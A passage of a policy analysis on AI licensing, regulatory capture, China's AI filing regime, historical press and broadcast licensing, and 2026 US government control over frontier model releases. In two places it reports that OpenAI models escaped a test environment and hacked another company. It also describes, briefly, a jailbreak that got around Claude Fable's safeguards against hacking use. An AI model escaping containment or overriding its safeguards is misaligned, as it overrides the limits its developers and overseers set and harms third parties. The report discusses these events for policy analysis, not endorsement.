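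OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models, so the restriction they opposed would have weakened some of their competitors. That is weak evidence against the capture theory, because signing the letter didn't commit either company to publish a model. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI was joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on US businesses using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He added that it would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal." He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims that open weights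 make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expected wide access to help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly weaponize a virus while a defence took years.

Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. Such testing is licensing, as the term is used here, if the government can forbid the release of a model that fails. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Amodei has proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could halt a dangerous release. A company can therefore oppose a ban on open models and still support a licensing requirement that some open models might not meet.

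Critics saw commercial motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't stop until it had managed to "kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, an investor at the venture firm Benchmark, said that open weights competed with the company's economic strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes both and compares the refusal with Anthropic's objection in June to a government order to bar foreigners from its best models. Anthropic argued then that other companies' models already had the capability in question. Supporters of open weights could make the same argument against a ban on Chinese models. The article also gives Anthropic's best reply, that selling access to a model under the developer's control differs from publishing one that anyone can copy and modify.

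Techdirt argued that if testing catches dangerous models regardless of how they were built, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hinders cheaper competitors. That argument is persuasive for misuse by criminals, but Amodei had proposed the crackdown to address a different danger, that China might overtake the United States by using American models to make up for its shortage of chips. Testing models before release would not prevent that. Anthropic also had a direct commercial interest, because the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Techdirt doubted the accusation because the Anthropic model had been available for so short a time.

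### "Pacing the Frontier"

Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

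The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By one count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The signatories include many of the most senior researchers.

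Some critics saw the statement as another attempt by leading companies to keep rivals out, which The Next Web called "a charge, not a proven motive". The statement creates no barrier itself. A slowdown, like a licence, would preserve the leaders' positions if it applied equally to every developer, but could let followers catch up if it applied only to the leaders. Amodei said Anthropic prefers to limit the best models and leave followers free to continue. The other signatories have not committed to that design.

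Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answered that a company that stops alone loses business to less cautious rivals. One signatory from OpenAI noted that an agreement among competitors to slow down could also raise antitrust problems. But companies can take smaller steps alone. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

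The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026). A developer that helps design such a framework, including outside checks on its own training, gives better evidence of its motives than one that only asks the federal government to prepare tools.

### Sacks and Amodei

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks argued that the company was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could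 easily comply with, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few companies through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can decentralize power, as courts do when they protect vulnerable people. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, citing the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047 and federal testing that would examine frontier models more rigorously than others. He added that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low. In his view, AI concentrates power whatever the rules are because better models need more computation, and open weights shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips.

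Sacks answered in nine posts. According to TechFeed, he cited Stigler's account of industries that acquire regulation for their own benefit, and pointed out that Anthropic had hired several AI officials from the Biden administration. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks compared a federal AI agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Sacks also argued that the United States would fall behind because China would not accept the same constraints. He summarized the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize."

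Amodei's point about exemptions answers the charge, also made in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, that such rules would crush a small start-up. He overstated it slightly, since SB 53 still requires a small developer to publish reports if its model exceeds the compute threshold. The exemptions also help less as a company nears the frontier. Amodei supports testing open-weight models at that stage, so a developer would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Its models would also become more dangerous then, so a company would favor the same rule whether it wanted to improve safety or hold back competitors.

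Sacks's evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Hiring former officials gives a company expertise and contacts, but it doesn't show that the company moved policy away from the public interest. Former Biden officials were unlikely to have much influence over the Trump administration, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models two months earlier. Kahn (2026) observed at the time that Amodei had not sought the administration's favour in the ways technology executives usually do. Sacks's warnings about queues and China don't depend on capture, and could be right even if Anthropic is sincere.

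Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. The comparison supports regulation in general but is a poor guide to frontier AI, where about five developers compete and losing one would matter far more than losing a restaurant. 404 Media pointed out that working for the president gave Sacks and Musk a more direct way to benefit their own companies and investments. Sacks, Musk and Amodei all have interests that are a reason to check their claims.

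### Observable tests

The R Street Institute accepts that companies may sincerely share safety advocates' concerns, but argues that the resulting rules still burden smaller firms. A company's motive therefore matters mainly for predicting what it will ask for once officials start writing the details.

An observation *E* helps to distinguish the motives only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does:

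odds of capture after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | capture) / P(*E* | concern).

General support for regulation is weak evidence of a company's motives, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose a company seeking protection has a 60 percent chance of supporting a licence that exempts small firms, and a sincerely worried company has an 80 percent chance. If the two motives are equally likely at the start, a company's support lowers the probability that it is seeking protection only from 50 to 43 percent. Support for a rule that delays the company's own products and leaves its closest rivals free would be stronger evidence. If a company seeking protection had a 5 percent chance of supporting that rule and a sincerely worried one had a 40 percent chance, support would lower the probability from 50 to 11 percent.

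Four tests look for more informative behaviour.

| Test | A company seeking protection would prefer | A sincerely worried company would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | Fixed costs and delays that weigh most on entrants | Costs that rise with a model's danger |
| Who is exempt? | Its own models | Any developer whose models pose little danger |
| Who writes the standard? | The company, or a body that it helps to fund and staff | Experts independent of every developer |
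| Does it support rules that hurt it? | Only if they hurt its rivals more | Yes, if they reduce the danger |

Delays before release can be very expensive for leading companies. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that frontier developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, each week of delay uses up about 4 percent of it. Anthropic's support for testing before release therefore counts in its favour, but less so if its competitors would have to wait too.

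SB 53 exempts small companies from its heavier duties, as Amodei says, but its compute threshold also excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anthropic itself published the figures that show this, and it probably didn't plan the gap when it endorsed the law. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models would cover these excluded models. Closing the gap would mostly add to Anthropic's own duties, so whether the company now asks California to do so would be a good test of its motives.

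The choice of who writes the standard raises more doubt. Amodei supports an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA. FINRA is the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers, and it is funded by the firms it oversees. A similar body for AI could hire specialists faster than a government agency, but the leading developers would be its natural source of money, staff and expertise. Critics could check who pays for it, how many board seats go to open-weight developers, and whether its tests assume safeguards that only a closed model can have.

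Companies rarely support rules that clearly hurt them. Anthropic opposed a ban on Chinese models that would have helped it, but it also fought the June order that restricted its own models. It might reply that it objects to improvised orders, not to testing under published rules, and its response to future decisions under such rules would show whether that is true. Its warnings may already have hurt it. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times analysis that found five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic this year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. Critics accused the company of helping to provoke the June order. If its warnings were only marketing, Anthropic would have had a reason to tone them down afterwards, but Amodei repeated them in July and August.

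Observers can apply these tests to every leading developer's lobbying on the bills now before Congress. The most useful evidence would be the exact amendments that companies send to legislators, which can differ from their public positions. For instance, a developer might publicly praise the MONITOR Act's approval requirement while privately asking for an exemption for models it uses only internally. Congress could reveal such differences by publishing the text each company submits.

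## Licensing and registration as state control: China, the press and broadcasting

The power to refuse permission lets a government ask for something in return. China's rules for generative AI, press licensing in seventeenth-century England and broadcast licensing in the United States have all given officials influence over what people could publish.

### How China's filing system works

In 2022, a Chinese regulation created a registry for recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app's users see next. Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the registry's full details were not public. In July 2023, seven central government bodies extended the approach to chatbots and image generators through the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

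The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without filing. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. An earlier draft required a security assessment for every public-facing service. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that this requirement generally covers all public-facing products, so the change made little difference in practice.

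A developer goes through four steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model, and writes up the results.
2. It applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and submits its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Officials get access to the model and run their own tests, often in several rounds.
4. The regulator completes the filing and publishes it, and the service can open to the public.

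An app that only calls a model already on file takes an easier route and registers with the local office.

The developer's own tests follow the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with eight kinds of content that violate socialist values. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the standard puts the regime's political security first. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others, and update them every month. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

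A separate test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether instead of giving acceptable answers.

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee approval. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on the 2024 draft, reports that provincial offices often ask for higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to refuse 97 percent of forbidden questions instead of 95, and to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The standard is officially a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the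 benchmark for filing in practice.

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. An earlier technical document had included an instruction for developers to watch for such dangers, but Bit Wise found that the 2024 draft left this out. China's experience is therefore poor evidence about whether licensing prevents catastrophes.

The political rules seem to affect the models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Chinese models refused or deflected questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. It also cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. Restrictions that Beijing wrote for its own public can therefore reach foreign users of an open-weight model. The study can't separate the effect of the filing tests from that of China's other censorship laws,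 which would give developers reason to be cautious even without the tests.

### What refusal or delay means

A developer without a required filing can't lawfully offer its service to the mainland public. Officials can order a developer that refuses to correct violations to suspend its service, and can block services that operate from abroad. The measures set no deadline for deciding on a filing and provide no appeal process. China has general laws for challenging administrative decisions, but a developer still waiting for a decision has no refusal to challenge.

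Formally, this is a registration system. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (2026) that regulators turned it into licensing by withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. The several rounds of official testing support that reading. A developer whose filing is delayed can still build an app on a rival's approved model, so a delay can make it that rival's customer.

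### Many firms under one censor

Despite these controls, the number of approved services has grown quickly. The regulator had 64 on file in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the total reached 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 apps registered with local offices as of 31 October 2026. New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

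China's government controls what a large and growing number of AI services may say, although critics of licensing often treat state control and a small number of firms as a single danger. Low testing costs may help explain the number of services, since developers run the required tests themselves, and industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hired an outside tester. The government also wants a large AI industry, and the measures include a commitment to encourage innovation.

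Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, so established companies had a chance to write it in a way that kept others out. Younger firms such as DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped draft it, and the number of filed services has quadrupled since the end of 2024, so any barrier the established companies created hasn't stopped entry. Having many firms may even strengthen the state's position. If a thousand similar services are available, officials can hold up one of them with little inconvenience to the public, and its owner has little bargaining power.

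The count is limited evidence about competition because it covers services, and one company can file several, so the number of firms is smaller. It gives no market shares, and the notice doesn't report how many applicants failed or gave up. Most of these services are also far from the frontier. China's experience shows that state control doesn't require a concentrated market, but it doesn't show how many frontier developers would survive a stricter and more expensive licence.

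### The English press, 1662 to 1695

English press licensing did combine censorship with monopoly. The Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 required every book to be licensed before printing. Bishops approved works of theology, and the secretaries of state approved works on history and politics. The act confined printing to London, York and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, and aimed to reduce the number of master printers to 20.

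Printers also had to enter each title in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Registration protected a member's exclusive right to print the book, and the guild's officers could search for illegal presses. These searches protected the Crown from criticism and guild members from competition, so the guild had a commercial reason to help the censor. A small number of known printers was also easier to watch.

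The act lapsed between 1679 and 1685, and Parliament let it expire for good in 1695. In the reasons it gave the Lords, the House of Commons complained about the guild's monopoly, licensers whose fees had no fixed limit, and imported books that went mouldy at the customs house awaiting inspection. It hardly mentioned freedom of expression. The philosopher John Locke had helped supply the arguments. Printers soon set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government could still prosecute an author for seditious libel, but only after publication and before a jury.

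The monopoly came from the cap on printers and the guild's exclusive rights. Censorship requires neither, and a licensing law for AI could leave both out. The guild lobbied to keep the act and lost, so incumbents who benefit from a licence can't always prevent its repeal, though the act had by then lasted 33 years, with one gap.

### American broadcasting and the threat of non-renewal

US television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and must operate in "the public interest". A licence usually lasts eight years, and the FCC rarely takes one away. Presidents have still seen renewal as a way to put pressure on broadcasters. In a White House recording from September 1972, Richard Nixon predicted that the Washington Post, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon,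 then contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations, but the Post kept both.

In April 2026 the FCC began an early review of the licenses of all eight stations that ABC owns. The licenses were not due for renewal until at least 2028, Commander reported in *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (2026). The FCC had not used its early-review power for more than half a century and had never reviewed all of one network's stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

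The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the reason for the review was possible racial discrimination in the company's diversity programmes. ABC and its owner, Disney, sued in August, arguing that the FCC was punishing the network for jokes and news coverage that President Trump disliked. They also accused it of passing over less intrusive options, according to Katz's *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney* (2026). Carr answered that the FCC had not decided on the renewals, so Disney was fighting "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (Hearn, 2026).

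On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review, finding that ABC was likely to win. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She also rejected the argument that a court had to wait for a refusal, saying the early review itself was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

ABC's lawyers said the network had already changed its programming under pressure. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) gives two examples: ABC put a talk-show interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and *The View*, a daytime discussion programme, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections. The lawyers had a reason to blame the FCC, since evidence of harm strengthened their case. If they are right, the threat changed what ABC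 broadcast without the FCC refusing a single licence, and the court protected the network only after the elections. The ruling is also preliminary, so the FCC could still win.

### How a safety check becomes leverage

The economics of such a threat are simple. Suppose that defying an official raises the chance of losing a licence by *p*, that losing it would cost the company *L*, and that giving in would cost *c*. The company does better by giving in whenever

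*c* < *p* × *L*.

In a hypothetical case, airing a programme worth $10 million raises a broadcaster's risk of losing a $5 billion licence by 2 percentage points. The expected loss is $100 million, so the broadcaster would drop the programme without being ordered to. Officials gain the most influence when a licence is worth far more than any single concession, as it would be for a leading AI developer.

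Five features increase the threat, and each has a legal remedy.

| Feature | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | The FCC's "public interest" standard | Published tests for named dangers |
| Discretion | Chinese provincial offices that ask for higher scores than the standard | One pass mark for every applicant |
| Secrecy | Chinese notices that list approvals but not refusals | Written reasons for each refusal |
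| No appeal | China's 2023 measures, which set out no route for developers | Review by an independent court or tribunal |
| Repeated approval | A separate licence for each English book | Approvals that last, and deadlines for decisions |

Vague criteria weaken the other protections. A court can check whether a model failed a published test, but it can hardly judge whether a chatbot harmed the national image. Delay can have the same effect as secrecy and the lack of an appeal combined, because until officials decide, they don't have to give a reason and the applicant may have no decision to appeal.

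Repeated approval matters more for AI than for television. If a rule covered each release, as the MONITOR Act would for advanced models, a developer that releases six models a year would need 48 approvals in the eight years that one broadcast licence lasts. Each application gives officials another chance to ask for a concession. Under China's standard, developers must also repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates, and Bit Wise found little clarity about which updates count.

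Loesel expects American officials to use such opportunities. A government might first ask a developer to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He considers this shift inevitable, but three cases aren't enough to establish that, especially since people remember abused licensing systems better than ones that worked.

### Legal limits in aviation and medicine

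Supporters of licensing can point to pilots, aircraft and medicines, where the US government has held the same power for decades and seldom used it to control opinion. For example, the maker of a large airliner must show that a full load of passengers can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. Because anyone can read the requirement and time the result, officials have little room to fail a manufacturer for its politics. If the Federal Aviation Administration refuses a pilot's certificate, the pilot can appeal to a separate agency and then to a federal court. The law gives the Food and Drug Administration 180 days to approve a new drug or offer its maker a hearing, although the two sides usually agree to take longer.

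These limits reduce *p*, because a regulator that wants to punish a company for an unrelated reason has to invent a technical failure and defend it before a judge. They work best when the licence concerns something measurable. In 2022 California made it professional misconduct for doctors to give patients misinformation about COVID-19, which put their licences at risk. Using licensing to judge doctors' advice came close to controlling speech, but a federal judge blocked the law within months, and the legislature repealed it in 2023.

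AI models produce speech, so a licence for them could resemble either an aircraft certificate or a broadcast licence. Testing whether a model can design a virus or break into a computer network measures an ability, and two laboratories can compare results, whereas testing for bias or misinformation requires an official to decide which opinions are correct. A law that limited the regulator to named abilities would remove much of its power over content, but it would also stop the regulator from acting on dangers the legislature hadn't foreseen.

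Some secrecy would remain even under a narrow law. The evacuation rule for airliners is public, but publishing the details of a test that checks whether a model can help make biological weapons could help an attacker. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to pass. A court could examine the test in a closed hearing with security-cleared experts, but the applicant's rivals and the public would still have to trust that the regulator had treated all applicants alike.

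Limits in a licensing law also bind the government only when it acts under that law. In June 2026 the United States had no licensing law for AI, but it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

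## Government control over model releases in the United States in 2026

President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI ten days before Anthropic withdrew those models. By early July, two leading developers had waited for the government's permission before offering their best models to the public.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump instructed security agencies to build a classified benchmark for those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose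 together. According to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the public may wait longer than 30 days under the final order because trusted partners get access first.

Under the order's disclaimer, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from finding a licensing power in that section, but another clause preserves every power they already hold under other laws. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than Fenwick's reading of it as a bar on turning the review into a licence. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. The government could therefore ask for a delay under the order and use a different law against a company that refused.

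### Two releases and a secret framework

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing by the non-profit group in a later lawsuit, gives the deadline for compliance as 90 minutes. Export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban extended to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no choice but to disable both models for everyone.

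Fable was the public version of Mythos, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had revealed only minor, known weaknesses, which rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

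On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable became available to the public again on 1 July, after 19 days. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for general release. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from OpenAI's case that the government was making policy for the whole industry rather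 than singling out Anthropic.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy sued for the text in September. On 30 October the White House cyber office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office did so despite a September agreement with the group.

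Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the office's index of those records. The framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that may use a model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were approving customers five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The office cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the framework's legal basis.

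### The Pentagon and the NSA

The Pentagon had separately been pressuring Anthropic since February. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that lets it exclude a company's products from defence contracts.

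Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

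The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any company that runs a closed model on its own servers. It is also hard to reconcile with officials' position during the June export controls, when they wanted Anthropic to control Fable more tightly.

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings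 but did not announce a pause. The request went further than control over releases because it applied to research. If only the two leaders paused, other laboratories could continue and perhaps catch up.

| Form of control | Legal basis | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Executive Order 14409, voluntary | Covered frontier models | Framework finished but secret |
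| Export controls | Export-control law | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June |
| Supply-chain designation | Two separate laws | Anthropic | One found unconstitutional, one upheld |
| Request to pause research | None made public | OpenAI and Anthropic | No pause announced |

### Licensing or an emergency measure

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball argued that its voluntary review would really be compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the government's handling of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. Adam Conner reached the same conclusion in an analysis for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argued that although no single step created a licensing system, the steps together did, because the export controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. In *The Many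 Open Questions* (2026), Conner later listed what outsiders could not establish: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

OpenAI's case fits the definition of de facto licensing well, since the company waited for permission that no law required. Anthropic's case was closer to a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The administration imposed controls after Anthropic refused, which supports the idea of a threat. But officials had also received the jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, so the refusal may not have prompted the controls.

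Uncertainty about how long a ban would last probably mattered more to OpenAI than the ban itself. If each day on the market has equal value, accepting a 12-day delay to avoid a 19-day ban makes sense only when the risk of a ban is above 63 percent (12/19). But when OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the controls on Fable had no end date. A 7 percent risk of a six-month ban would have been enough to justify the same delay.

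The best argument for the government is that it needed time to prepare. The official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The controls ended in less than three weeks, which fits a temporary precaution better than an attempt to ruin Anthropic. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

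The fear of AI hacking later became more credible when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. But this happened before OpenAI released the models, so a review that begins when a company is ready to launch might have come too late.

Outsiders can't tell whether withdrawing Fable made anyone safer, because they can't check what the jailbreak let users do. The withdrawal achieved little if the jailbreak gave users abilities they could also get from GPT-5.5, but if it opened up the full abilities of Mythos, 19 days may have been valuable to the people repairing vulnerable software. Anthropic had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, and the government has not published its evidence.

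*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's benchmark is useful because a workable mandatory system would need a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The center considers this a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order. Keeping the benchmark classified, however, prevents outside researchers from finding errors in it.

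### Who gained and who lost

The trusted partners gained most clearly. They could use a new model to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had access to it, and start building products before their competitors. The White House cyber office says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received. If AI companies supplied those lists, the government would usually have considered only businesses that were already customers of a leading developer. The names are secret, so nobody can check whether political favour played a part. The Center for American Progress imagined one political party getting early access before an election while the other did not, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

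Foreign users had the least protection. A hospital in Toronto or a bank in Mumbai could have lost access in a single evening to a tool it relied on, with nobody to appeal to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks are another fixed cost and are hardest for small companies that sell through other firms' apps. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. That is plausible, especially since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, but no published figures show how many customers switched because of the controls.

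OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 while Fable was unavailable, but the government delayed OpenAI's next model before Fable returned. Amazon develops its own models, but it also owns a large stake in Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, so its apparent role does not suggest a simple plot by a competitor.

Smaller developers were mainly disadvantaged by a lack of information. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions of the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. The signatories came from across the political spectrum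 and included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the conservative Americans for Prosperity.

The immediate harm to these developers is probably limited. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers keep their code private. If so, open-weight developers avoid its delays, which gives them an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Most small companies with closed models are probably too far from the frontier to need a review. The secrecy does the most harm when such a company nears the frontier, because it then has to raise money but can't tell investors what the government will require or how long approval will take.

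### Entrenchment or subjection to the executive

The events of June and July don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The government acted against the wishes of the companies it restrained, and there is no evidence that a rival arranged the restraints. Some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). These companies wanted rules they could plan around, rather than the control over entry that Stigler's theory predicts an industry will seek.

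The executive branch's power over the leading developers is much easier to see than any effect on how many there are. The developers that led in June still led in December, but six months is too short to show whether potential entrants gave up.

Arbitrary control can nevertheless favour large firms. Anthropic still made an operating profit in the second quarter, which included almost all of the time that Fable was withdrawn. A start-up with one product and a few months of cash might not have survived the withdrawal. Large companies can also afford people in Washington to learn what officials want, and this knowledge is more valuable when the framework is secret. A government can therefore make the leading companies less independent while making their market positions safer, much as the Crown controlled the London printers while protecting their monopoly.

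### Criteria, deadlines and courts

Published criteria would have changed the June dispute most. Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which reveals a little information in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. If the rule had allowed officials to suspend a model only for a universal jailbreak, both sides would have had a factual question to settle. A stricter rule might have justified the suspension, but it would also have applied to GPT-5.5. The government could publish such a standard and still keep the test questions secret.

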